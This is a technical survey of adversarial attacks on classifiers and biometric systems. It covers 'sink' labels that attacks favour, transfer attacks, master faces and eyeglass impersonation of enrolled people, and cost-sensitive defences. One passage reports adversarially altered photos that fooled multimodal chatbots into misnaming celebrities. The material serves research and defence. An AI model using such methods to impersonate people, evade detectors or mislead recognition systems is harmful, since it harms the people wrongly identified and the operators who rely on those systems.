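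In the simplest case, there is a set $S$ of source classes and a set $T$ of useful labels. If an attack $A$ turns the picture $x$ into $A(x)$ within the budget, the group-based robustness is

$$\mathrm{Rob}_{S\to T}(A) = \Pr_{x\sim S}\{f(A(x)) \notin T\}.$$

The full definition also lets the labels that are useful to an attacker depend on the source. To make a car brake suddenly, an attacker could get a 120 km/h sign classified as any of four much lower limits or any of three signs that order a stop. With a 20 km/h sign, only the three stopping signs would work. The definition also covers goals that need several successes at once, such as opening a bank vault that requires three different members of staff to agree.

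Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several networks on GTSRB, a dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign, varying only the random starting weights. Group-based robustness correlated weakly at best with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness, with coefficients mostly between −0.4 and 0.4. A network that scores well on those three measures can therefore do badly against this attacker.

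They also designed losses for the attacker. One of them is

$$\ell = \sum_{i\notin T} \max\big(0,\; z_i + \delta - \max_{t\in T} z_t\big),$$

where $z$ again stands for the logits and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. The loss reaches zero when some useful label has a higher score than every useless one. At each step, the attack pushes towards whichever useful label is ahead.

The group compared two such losses with aiming at one useful label picked at random, and with attacking every useful label in turn. Besides GTSRB, they used photographs of 60 people (PubFig), and ImageNet classes as stand-ins for a larger set of people:

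| Dataset | Useful labels | Success relative to one random useful label | Success relative to trying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3 to 7 | 1.04 to 2.56 times | 0.62 to 1.04 times |
| PubFig | 10 to 50 | 1.19 to 6.22 times | 0.30 to 1.21 times |
| ImageNet | 10 to 50 | 7.37 to 41.53 times | 0.62 to 1.15 times |

With 50 useful labels on ImageNet, trying them all took about 280 seconds for ten pictures, and the new losses took about five.

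The ImageNet gains are large because these networks had gone through adversarial training, so attacks often couldn't reach a random label but could reach another useful one. The easiest useful label can differ from picture to picture, so these gains don't require a sink. But a sink among the useful labels would help attackers from many source classes. If 50 people share a privilege, an attacker can gain it by impersonating whichever of them is easiest to impersonate.

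In the vault example, the burglars can also use a table of weak pairs, which shows how often the attack turned each burglar's class into each staff member's on separate pictures. They can then try the most promising pairs first. On PubFig, this took 13% to 60% of the attempts that a random order needed, and on ImageNet it took 11% to 93%.

Looking at the scores of the actual pictures worked much better on ImageNet, where the best strategies needed only 1% to 9% of the attempts. The class table's one advantage is that the burglars can prepare it before they know exactly what the camera will see. However, the attackers in these experiments had full access to the network and could have tested their attempts beforehand on their own computers. For them, fewer attempts mostly means less computing time. Reducing the number of attempts would matter more to someone who has to make each one at the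 bank.

### An attacker who works blind

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strictest version of an attack without access. The attacker prepares the altered input on a surrogate, or stand-in model, without querying the real system. The attack succeeds only if that input also works on the real system.

Making a model predict a chosen class is much harder under these conditions. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that it is far more difficult to push an unseen model to a specific class than to fool it, and Ozbulak and colleagues call the targeted success rate on ImageNet "abysmally lower". *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes targeted attacks as particularly challenging, even though its attackers may query the real system while they train their surrogate. *Contract And Conquer*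 (2026) adds that transferred attacks are not guaranteed to succeed at all.

A blind attacker will therefore often cause an error but get a label the victim's network already ranked highly, rather than the one the attacker intended.

A sink can help an attacker most in this case. Suppose a blind attack causes some error half the time, but produces a chosen label only 5% of the time when targeted. If the privileged label receives 30% of all errors, an untargeted attack produces it 15% of the time, three times as often as a targeted one. With ten classes and errors spread evenly, the untargeted attack would produce it 5.6% of the time, so the attacker would gain almost nothing by not targeting it.

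Blind attackers are getting better at making a model output the label they choose, but their success still depends heavily on which label that is. The attacks in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, for example, usually produced "bicycle" but seldom "road".

Keeping a model secret is not enough to protect it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested attacks between all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 programs that detect faked media. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a design or training data, but they also transferred between less similar ones. A detector that resisted attacks built on one surrogate model could still fail against attacks built on another. Because these detectors choose only between "real" and "fake", any error on a fake labels it "real", so the attacker doesn't have to steer the error toward a particular class.

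### Which attackers still gain from a sink

A sink is most useful to an attacker who can't reliably reach a chosen class, either because they lack access to the model or because their method is crude. It adds little for an attacker with full access, enough time and a large budget. For example, the single-step attack that Wei and colleagues tried on a picture of a 1 could easily get it classified as "8" but never as "6".

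A sink can also matter to a skilled attacker who can make only small changes to a picture. On Food-30 at 400×400, a typical change of 1.9 brightness steps was enough to cause some error on 90% of the pictures. Reaching the average chosen label took 3.1 steps, and reaching the hardest took 4.0. With a limit of two steps, an attacker can change the label of most pictures but often can't choose the new one, so a privileged label is at risk mainly if it lies close to many pictures. The targeted test by Medi and colleagues, in which "cat" was easier to reach than "deer", also allowed only small changes.

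### False alarms and missed threats

If the sink is an alarm class, attacks on harmless inputs set off false alarms, and people may start to ignore the alarms. If the sink is "benign", real threats pass unnoticed. When the only labels are "danger" and "no danger", the source class matters as much as the target.

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) measures both errors in intrusion detectors for a car's internal network. The car's control units exchange messages of up to eight bytes, and the detector labels each one benign or malicious. The data were 1,551,508 messages from a real vehicle, 96.8% of them benign. Hossain and Moriano tested four detectors based on decision trees and a small neural network. Their attacks could change each byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or 5. They computed the changes on a neural network and reused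 them on the tree-based detectors.

The attacks never turned more than 1.8% of benign messages into false alarms, but in some tests the detectors missed every altered malicious message. The size of the second figure is partly misleading, as these results for PGD with a limit of 5 show:

| Forged message | Detector | Missed before the attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse light on | Decision tree | 1.8% | 95.0% |
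| Reverse light off | Random forest | 43.8% | 99.7% |
| Engine coolant temperature | Neural network | 100% | 100% |

The neural network missed all 88 forged temperature messages before the attack, so the attack couldn't make its detection any worse. The test under attack also used only six messages. The first row is much better evidence that an attack can get messages misclassified as "benign".

Even there, the cause isn't clear. The decision tree's misses stayed at 1.8% under FGSM and a many-step version of it, and rose only under PGD. PGD starts from a random point, and a tree that has learned the exact bytes of the forged messages might miss them after almost any change. Adding random noise of the same size would test this. Hossain and Moriano also don't claim that an altered message still has its original effect on the car, so some missed messages may have become harmless.

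Adversarial examples probably land in "benign" partly because that class is common. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) varied the balance between two classes and found that inputs from the rarer class were easier to push into the common one than the reverse. When the rarer class made up 20% of the data, attacks on its inputs worked regardless of the source model.

The bell-curve formula from the previous section predicts this. In the car data, benign messages outnumber malicious ones by 30 to 1. With the same distance of 3 and standard deviation of 1, this ratio would move the boundary 1.14 units from the midpoint toward the mean of the rare class, which is 1.5 units away. Typical malicious messages would then lie very close to the "benign" region before any attack.

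A low rate of false alarms can still do a lot of harm, because the formula for $H$ multiplies that rate by the number of attacked inputs. If an attacker could alter all 1.5 million benign messages, a rate of 1.8% would cause about 27,000 false alarms, more than half the number of malicious messages in the dataset.

### Blame

An attacker who evades recognition may be misidentified as someone else. Lin and colleagues point out that a bank loses nothing if its system mistakes one attacker, Eve, for another, Mallory. That is true for the bank, but Mallory may be suspected of a burglary she had no part in. The costs $c_{ij}$ should therefore include harm to the people whose labels the system assigns. If one person's label is a sink, that person would repeatedly become a suspect.

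The labels in ResynthDB name image generators, so an error attributes a picture to the wrong company's product. Someone who only wants to hide a fake's origin will cause such an error without choosing which company is blamed. Choosing the company isn't hard either. At 400×400, a typical change of 0.9 brightness steps was enough to get 90% of the pictures assigned to the average target generator, even on the most robust network.

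A sink's label is also weaker evidence of which generator made a picture. Suppose that ten generators each made 100 pictures, that the classifier makes no errors without an attack, and that an attacker gets 20 pictures from each generator mislabelled. If the errors spread evenly, the classifier gives each label to 80 pictures correctly and 20 wrongly, so an accusation based on that label is right 80% of the time. If half of the 180 mislabelled pictures from the other nine generators get the tenth generator's label, the classifier gives that label to 80 pictures correctly and 90 wrongly, so an accusation based on it is right only about 47% of the time.

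## Impersonation in face and voice recognition

Most face and voice recognition systems don't work like the classifiers in the earlier sections, and the differences change what an attack sink is.

### Three tasks

A modern face recognition network turns a picture into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers, instead of having a separate output for each person. It is trained to give pictures of the same person similar templates. To enrol someone, the operator stores that person's template without changing the network. The system then computes a similarity $s$ between a new picture $x$ and a stored template $t_k$, usually the cosine of the angle between the template of $x$ and $t_k$. Speaker recognition systems likewise score how well a recording fits a stored voice.

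The system uses the score differently depending on the task. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) distinguishes verification, which checks whether someone is the person they claim to be, from identification, which searches a whole database. A closed-set identification system must pick someone from the database, while an open-set system can also return "unknown".

| Task | Answer | What an attack sink becomes |
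|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | The enrolled person with the highest score | Someone who is the best match for many attackers |
| Verification | "Accept" if the score for the claimed person exceeds a threshold $\tau$, otherwise "reject" | Someone whom many attackers can pass as |
| Open-set identification | The best match if its score exceeds $\tau$, otherwise "unknown" | Someone who is the best match for many attackers, with a high enough score |

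Closed-set identification is the recognition task most like ordinary classification, because the system assigns each picture to one of the enrolled people. A sink here is a hub, meaning an enrolled person who is the nearest neighbour of unusually many others.

In verification there is no such competition. Each claim is a separate test, so one picture can pass as several people. The basic measure for person $k$ is

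$$\mathrm{FMR}_k = \Pr\{s(x,t_k) > \tau \mid x \text{ shows someone else}\}.$$

The system's false match rate (FMR) is the average of the false match rates for all enrolled people, and operators control it by choosing the threshold $\tau$. If everyone has one stored template and the same threshold, all the acceptance regions in template space have the same size. A sink's errors must then come from where its region lies, either because attackers' templates are common there or because an attack can easily move them there.

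In open-set identification, most errors may fall into the "unknown" class. This is harmless at a locked door, which stays locked for anyone unknown, but it lets a wanted person go undetected when a camera searches a watchlist.

A small risk of a false match also grows with the size of the database searched. If a picture matches a random enrolled person with probability $\rho$, *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) gives the chance that it matches at least one of $N$ people as $1-(1-\rho)^N$. With $\rho = 0.01\%$ and 10,000 people, that is 63%. The formula assumes that the enrolled people are independent draws from the population, which is not true of relatives or members of one ethnic group.

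### Lambs and wolves

Speech researchers named such people long before anyone wrote about adversarial examples. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) calls a speaker a lamb if a randomly chosen other person is exceptionally likely to be mistaken for that speaker. A wolf is exceptionally likely to be mistaken for other people. Goats are hard to recognise, and the remaining speakers are sheep.

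In a table with the true speakers as rows and the claimed speakers as columns, a lamb has many false acceptances in its column and a wolf has many in its row. An attack sink is therefore a lamb, except that the errors in its column come from attacks instead of happening by accident. A wolf differs from a class that is easy to leave, because in verification a wolf can pass as ten other people and still pass as himself.

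*How Unique Is a Face* (2021) lists four later additions that combine being recognised with being imitated:

| | Easy to imitate | Hard to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Chameleon | Dove |
| Hard to recognise | Worm | Phantom |

The digits that Papernot's group attacked on LeNet fit three of the four categories. The digits 0 and 8 would be chameleons because they are hard to leave and easy to reach, 9 would be a worm, and 1 and 7 would be phantoms.

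Doddington and colleagues looked for the animals in telephone recordings from a 1998 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. To keep out other differences, they used only female speakers, 30-second test recordings and one type of microphone. The evaluation had compared each recording with only ten stored voices, so they reran one system, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, on all combinations, which gave 399,462 comparisons between different speakers.

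They averaged the scores for each pair of speakers and found that the averages depended on whose voice was stored, at the 1% significance level, and also on who was speaking. So some speakers were more lamb-like or more wolf-like than chance would explain. But the highest impostor score for each stored voice showed no separate group of lambs, and the researchers thought a continuum more likely than distinct types. They also warned that the speakers' telephones could account for some of the differences between speakers.

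The rankings of speakers as lambs and as wolves correlated only weakly, at about 0.26. One might expect a stronger correlation in a face recognition system that uses the cosine, because the cosine of two templates is the same whichever one is stored. A picture that makes someone a lamb when the operator stores it would also make that person a wolf if the camera captured the same picture. A person can still be a lamb without being a wolf, or the reverse, when the stored picture and the later one differ in lighting, age or expression.

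### Whether a lamb stays a lamb

An attacker who finds the lambs on one system can exploit them on another only if the same people are lambs on both. The 1998 study doesn't show whether this is the case, because it compared only goats across systems. Just one system had scored enough pairs of different speakers to identify lambs.

Later work often had the same limit. *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie* found goats, lambs and wolves in a well-known collection of face pictures, but only "within the constraints" of that collection. Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Biometric zoos* that earlier studies had looked for these animals in one algorithm's results on one dataset.

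Iris recognition provides the most direct evidence that being a lamb is not a fixed trait. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports 12 exhaustive tests on a single database of iris pictures, with three sizes of iris code, two ways of encoding the texture and two rules for the safety margin. Which people counted as lambs or wolves depended on these settings as well as on the people. For faces, *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) found that a person's category also changes with the conditions in which the picture was taken.

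Some of a lamb's resemblance to other people could still be independent of the system. *Hunting for Wolves in Speaker Recognition* (2010) proposed comparing speakers by pitch, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and similar features, which are properties of the recording, not of any one recogniser. Overall, though, a person is a lamb only for a particular system and particular pictures, much as an MNIST digit was an easy target only for a particular network and attack.

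### Eyeglass frames and six targets

All of these studies counted accidental matches. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the best-known experiment on deliberate impersonation, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames. They computed the patterns with full access to the networks, which identified people from a closed set.

They first simulated the attack on digital pictures. When the attack could change the whole face, every impersonation succeeded. When it could change only the frames, every attempt still succeeded on networks that recognized 10 and 143 people, but 91.67% succeeded on a network that recognized 2,622. They suggested that some attempts failed because other people's regions lay between the attacker and the target.

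Then three of the authors put on printed frames and posed for a camera, each trying to pass as two randomly chosen people. The last column counts only pictures for which the network's probability for the target exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one:

| People in network | Attacker | Target | Success | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
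| 10 | South Asian woman, 24 | A male co-author, 24 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The threshold turns closed-set identification into open-set identification, and it widened the gap in attack success between targets. Attacks on Owen and Powell stopped working, while those on Malkovich and Daly succeeded as often as before.

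We can't tell from the table whether Malkovich and Daly are lambs or just good matches for their attackers, because only one person tried to impersonate each target. Sharif and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends on the pair, with some targets particularly hard for some attackers. Each percentage also comes from 30 to 50 pictures of one person wearing one pair of frames in one session, which is much weaker evidence than 30 to 50 separate attempts.

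The co-author in the second row may have been easy to impersonate for a simpler reason. He was the only person who wore glasses in the pictures used to train the smaller network. He had trouble evading that network with printed frames, and the group conjectured that it had learned to associate glasses with him. If so, anyone wearing glasses would have been closer to being classified as him, and his label was a small attack sink created by the training data. Photographing the same attacker in plain glasses would have tested this.

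Difficulty also depends on the method, so a target who is hard to impersonate with one method may be easy with another. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) reports an average impersonation success rate of about 70% for its newer eyeglass attack, compared with 31% for earlier work.

### Master fingerprints and master faces

A master face is a single picture that passes as many different people. It is an artificial wolf. The people it passes as need not be lambs, and the attacker doesn't need to know who is enrolled. Its strength is its coverage, the share of enrolled people it matches:

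$$\mathrm{coverage}(x) = \frac{|\{k : s(x,t_k) > \tau\}|}{N}.$$

The expected coverage of an ordinary picture of a stranger is the false match rate. If an attacker got a master face enrolled, many people could pass as that fictional person, which would make the picture a lamb.

The five-class example from the section on similarity shows how a wolf can impersonate people who are not lambs. Suppose a system accepts any two points within 3.5 units of each other as the same person. A picture at Centre lies 3 units from each of the four outer means, so it passes as all four people. Those four can't pass as one another, because their means are at least 4.24 units apart.

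The idea began with fingerprints. Phone sensors are often small and capture only part of a finger, and a partial print has fewer distinguishing features, so one artificial "master print" can match many people. In 2021, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported a similar result for full faces, which had seemed a harder case. A single generated face could match more than 20% of the people in a test set, at a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggested that such faces come from dense areas of template space. In their simulations, master faces mostly still worked when the attacker presented them to a camera.

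*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) then tested both groups' published master faces on six newer recognition models and three larger datasets. At the same false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched 0.01% to 0.31% of people, compared with 17% to 22% in the earlier tests on people not used to build the faces. Their scores looked like those of ordinary strangers. Both groups had used much of one of the three datasets to build their faces, but the faces did no better on it. The earlier attacks therefore probably succeeded because the attackers had built the faces for particular recognition models.

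Terhörst and colleagues also argued from geometry that master faces would be of little use against better systems. They imagined a template space in which no two people match, and compared how many people fit into the space with how many can fit around one master face. As the number of dimensions $d$ increases, the first number grows exponentially and the second only as $d^3$. By their fitted formulas, a space with 128 dimensions and a typical threshold has room for about $10^{26}$ people, of whom one master face could match some 70,000.

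These formulas extrapolate from at most ten dimensions, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful. The bigger problem is the assumption that no two people match. If real templates were spread evenly over a space with hundreds of dimensions, accidental matches would almost never happen at ordinary thresholds. As Paik and Hwang point out, a measurable false match rate is a sign that faces cluster.

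Their own attack, published in August 2026, exploits that crowding on the system it is aimed at. Many companies build their face login on a commercial service and say which one. An attacker can buy access to the same service and use its scores to build master faces tuned to it, at a cost of about $100 in the main experiment. For Amazon's service at a false match rate of 0.01%, an attacker with a limited number of tries would pass as a random person from one standard dataset this often:

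| Tries | Ordinary pictures | Master faces built on another network | Master faces tuned to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049% | 0.039% | 0.143% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.091% | 0.199% |
| 30 | 0.294% | 0.468% | 0.817% |

With few tries, the faces built on another network were no better than ordinary pictures, which agrees with Terhörst and colleagues. The tuned faces matched about two to three times as often as ordinary pictures. A match with any one person is still unlikely. In a search of 1,000 enrolled people, however, applying the formula above to the first row gives a 39% chance of at least one match with ordinary pictures and a 76% chance with tuned faces.

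The largest improvements were 9.5-fold on an openly available network and 6.6-fold on Amazon's service, both with five tries and a false match rate of 0.001%. I would not lean on those two figures,

 because very few people stand behind them. On a second dataset of 10,572 people, the same settings gave improvements of 4.0 and 1.75 times, and the tuned faces passed as only about four people on the open network and one or two on Amazon's service. Paik and Hwang also worked with digital pictures and didn't attack any real deployment.

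The master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnic groups, so people evidently can't reliably tell from a picture whom a wolf can impersonate.

### Newer attacks on chosen people

Attacks that impersonate a chosen person have also improved, but papers mostly report averages over targets. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reconstructs a face that a system accepts as the target. It succeeded 33% to 89% of the time on three systems whose internals the attacker could not access. The paper attributes the differences between systems to how unevenly each one spreads its templates, the same crowding that helps master-face attacks.

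*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) shows how a successful impersonator differs from a wolf, since the attacker comes to resemble only the target. The attack adds a printed-looking patch to the picture. On the FaceNet network, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but the similarity to random other people rose only from 20% to 22%. The attack succeeded 27% of the time on FaceNet and 54% on a ResNet-50, where the similarity to random other people was already 68% before the attack.

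*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports attack success rates by demographic group. In one test without access to the system's internals, the rate was 84.9% with a set of male faces and 65.9% with a set of female faces. In another setting, the gap was about three points. These rates are for sets of pictures, so they don't rank individual targets.

The closest thing to a full table of attackers and targets comes from chatbots that can look at pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each one to resemble each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures. They prepared the changes on public models, with a budget of 8/255, and asked four commercial models who was in the picture:

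| Model | Failed to name the real celebrity | Named the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Hiding a face was much easier than making it pass for a chosen person's. The study paired each target with nine sources, so it is better designed than the eyeglass study for finding lambs, the people who are easy to impersonate. But the published results are broken down by gender and race, not by celebrity. It would also help to know which names the models returned when they identified a face as neither the real person nor the target. A name that came up often in those cases would be a sink in the sense used for untargeted attacks.

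### From accidental matches to deliberate ones

No published study seems to have measured both accidental matches and deliberate impersonation for the same enrolled people. It is therefore an open question whether lambs are also easier to impersonate on purpose, in both face and voice recognition.

There is a simple reason to expect some connection. An attacker has to raise the score for the target above $\tau$, and strangers start out closer to $\tau$ when the target is a lamb. But the advantage may be small. Suppose that strangers' scores for an average person follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08, that their scores for a lamb have a mean of 0.04, and that the threshold is 0.30. An attack adds the same amount to every score:

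| Amount added by the attack | Success against the average person | Success against the lamb | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accidental matches) | 0.009% | 0.058% | 6.5 |
| 0.28 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Accidental matches come from the far end of the curve, so a small shift in the curve greatly changes how many there are. A strong attack moves the whole curve past the threshold, making nearly everyone easy to impersonate. Lambs should therefore matter most to weak attackers, as sinks did in the previous section.

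Human mimics are weak attackers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which professional impersonators raised a speaker verification system's false acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. Most of their successes may have been matches that would have happened without any mimicry, so accidental matches are probably a good guide to whom a mimic can imitate.

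The example also assumes that an attack raises every target's score equally. Real attacks may not, since some classes' scores rise much faster than others when a picture changes. If this rate varies a lot from person to person, the people who are easiest to impersonate on purpose may not be the lambs. To find out, researchers could rank several hundred enrolled people by how often others match them by accident, have the same attackers target each of them with the same small budget, and compare the two rankings on more than one system.

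### Demographic lines

*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* notes that face recognition systems accidentally match people from the same demographic group more often than people from different groups. A person can therefore be a lamb in one place and not in another. Suppose the false match rate is 0.1% within groups and 0.01% between them. If 80% of the strangers at a door belong to the enrolled person's group, that person's false match rate is 0.082%. If only 20% do, it is 0.028%.

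Database searches make such differences larger. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) warns that a small rise in one-to-one false matches can cause many more wrong identifications in a large database, particularly if the people in it are demographically similar, as they can be in police work.

Deliberate impersonation follows this pattern less clearly. In the eyeglass study, a man passed as Milla Jovovich and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man, but a man had trouble passing as Clive Owen. Six pairs of attacker and target are too few to show a pattern either way.

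Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked better between celebrities of the same gender, which matches the accidental pattern. Men were easier targets than women whatever the gender of the source, and attempts to make men pass as women had the lowest success rate, 23%. Sharing a race didn't always help. The success rate was 62% among the white celebrities and also among the South Asian ones, but at most 29% for every pairing that involved Black celebrities, even with one another.

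The researchers call these results preliminary, and they cover only three white, three Black and two South Asian celebrities. The 62% for South Asians is five successes in eight attempts, from two altered pictures shown to four models. Pose, camera angle and the composition of the photographs could also explain the differences. To separate the effect of demographic group from that of being a lamb, a study would have to compare lambs with other people in the same group, and nobody seems to have done that with adversarial attacks.

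## What reduces the pull of a sink class

A defender can change how a classifier is trained, treat a privileged label with more suspicion when the classifier outputs it, or monitor how often each label is output in use. If a remedy only makes a label harder to reach, the images kept out of it may end up under another wrong label.

### Where the errors go instead

The five-class example shows how this displacement can happen. Centre's mean is at the origin, the four outer means are 3 units away, and the boundaries start out halfway. Now move Centre's boundary inward by 0.7 on all four sides:

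| From | To | Boundaries halfway | Boundary moved inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outer mean | Centre's region | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| An outer mean | The nearest other outer region | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Centre's mean | An outer region | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose there are 100 pictures at each mean, the attack's budget is 2.15, and it makes the smallest change that works. With the boundaries halfway, the classifier misclassifies all 500 attacked pictures, 400 of them as Centre. After the boundaries move, it still misclassifies all 500, but none as Centre and 125 as each outer class.

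With a budget of 2.0, the same move would have protected all 400 outer pictures. So an emptier column can mean that pictures are safe or that they ended up in another class, and the budget can determine which. Centre's own pictures are worse off either way, because they now lie only 0.8 from the boundary.

Tian and colleagues give the clearest counts for attacked cats from a real network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. This form of adversarial training penalises differences between the network's predictions for a clean picture and its attacked version. When they cut the weight of this penalty for dogs from 6 to 0.5, accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. With 1,000 test pictures of each animal, the network classified 74 more cats correctly but 89 fewer dogs.

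Combining this change with the white backgrounds described earlier raised the number of correctly labelled cats from 262 to 435. Six wrong labels, mainly "dog", lost 270 pictures between them, but "airplane", "automobile" and "truck" gained 97, so about a third of those errors shifted to other wrong labels. The result is also hard to use in practice, because the group whitened the background only of pictures it already knew to be cats.

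Some methods trade robustness between classes on purpose. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), Lee and colleagues' DAFA method tunes its weights and margins to encourage such trades between similar classes.

### Training against the errors that cost something

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that ordinary robust training spends much of a network's capacity on errors that no attacker would profit from. Their method starts from a table of costs $c_{yt}$, one for each source class $y$ and target class $t$, like the costs in the harm formula. For each picture $x$ and target $t$ it computes $J_\epsilon(x,t)$, a guaranteed minimum for the true class's lead over $t$ anywhere within the budget. If this number is positive, no allowed change can produce $t$. Training then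 adds the following penalty to the usual loss on clean pictures:

$$\alpha \,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{t} c_{yt}\, e^{-J_\epsilon(x,t)}\Big).$$

A target with zero cost drops out of the sum. With a cost of 1, the logarithm is 0.13 for a guaranteed lead of 2 and 1.31 for a lead of −1. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to clean accuracy.

To protect one label, the defender sets the penalty to 1 in that label's column and 0 everywhere else. The table compares networks trained this way with a network trained against all errors equally. The perturbation budget was 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is a quarter of the usual one for that dataset.

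| Protected label | Pictures of other classes not proved safe: equal training | Protected | Clean error: equal training | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST "1" | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| MNIST "5" | 3.10% | 0.29% | 3.39% | 3.24% |
| MNIST "8" | 5.24% | 0.54% | 3.39% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 "deer" | 16.99% | 3.77% | 31.80% | 26.69% |
| CIFAR-10 "ship" | 9.42% | 3.06% | 31.80% | 24.80% |

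For the digit 1, the number of pictures not proved safe fell from 198 to 12. These counts are upper limits on an attacker's success, so they don't depend on the choice of attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, probably because the network had fewer errors to guard against.

The gain shrinks as more types of error are penalized. When every error on an odd digit was penalized, covering half of all pairs of true and predicted digits, the share not proved safe fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%.

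Weighting errors by cost doesn't help against attacks without robust training. In another test, Zhang and Evans gave high costs to changes that turn a digit into a larger one, as a cheque forger might want. An ordinary cost-weighted loss cut the average cost of clean errors from 0.054 to 0.016, but the cost under attack stayed at 85.197.

The reported totals cover only the errors that training penalizes. Nothing in the penalty stops the network from becoming weak against the others, and on an MNIST network without robust training, the method couldn't rule out any source–target pair. Protecting "1" may therefore leave other digits easier to reach than training that protects all digits equally, which is acceptable if those labels are harmless.

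Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If that label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and a costly label gets $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

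in Euclidean length can produce the costly label. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a runner-up with 10% of the votes is out of reach up to a length of 0.64, and a privileged label with 1% up to 0.90.

When the error to prevent was calling a CIFAR-10 cat a dog, the newer training method proved 93.5% of cats safe, with an overall accuracy of 80.9%. The older method proved 92.4% safe, but its overall accuracy was only 61.2%. On ImageNet, guarding street signs against every error raised the share proved safe from 58% to 84% and lowered overall accuracy from 58.4% to 53.4%.

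Their error tables also contain the most worrying case of displacement. They trained one CIFAR-10 network to avoid mistaking cats for any other class and compared it with a similar method that ignores costs. On unaltered pictures, the error rate for cats fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, but the share of dogs labelled "cat" rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Errors under attack followed a similar trend for both animals. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because only errors on cats carried a cost. For a privileged label it would be a serious security problem, since the training made rightful holders easier to recognise by letting in many more outsiders. Protecting such a label also requires costs for mistaking other classes for it (its column in the cost matrix), not just for mistaking it for other classes (its row).

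### Making every class equally robust

Most recent work aims instead to raise the accuracy of the weakest class. But a model can be equally accurate on every class and still have a sink. In the four-class table, "cat" was a sink even though the model still classified 60 of the 100 pictures in each class correctly.

A few methods influence which classes attacks lead to. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) separates the unequal difficulty of source classes from the unequal pull of target classes. To address the unequal pull, it spreads the attacks used in training evenly across the labels.

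*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar when a small network learns robustness from a larger one without the original training data. Attacks on the small network succeeded much more often with some target classes than with others, so *FERD* penalizes its training attack when the attacked prediction is far from uniform across classes. Together with extra training pictures for weak classes, this raised the worst class's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.1 percentage points under FGSM, but only by 2.7 under PGD-20 and 6.4 under AutoAttack. These figures measure how often the worst class's own pictures are classified correctly, so they don't show whether fewer attacks ended in the sink class.

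Jin and colleagues add a penalty on the whole table of errors to the training loss. They set the table's diagonal to zero and penalise its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. Because counts of errors have no useful gradient, they replace each count with a smooth measure of how wrong the predictions are.

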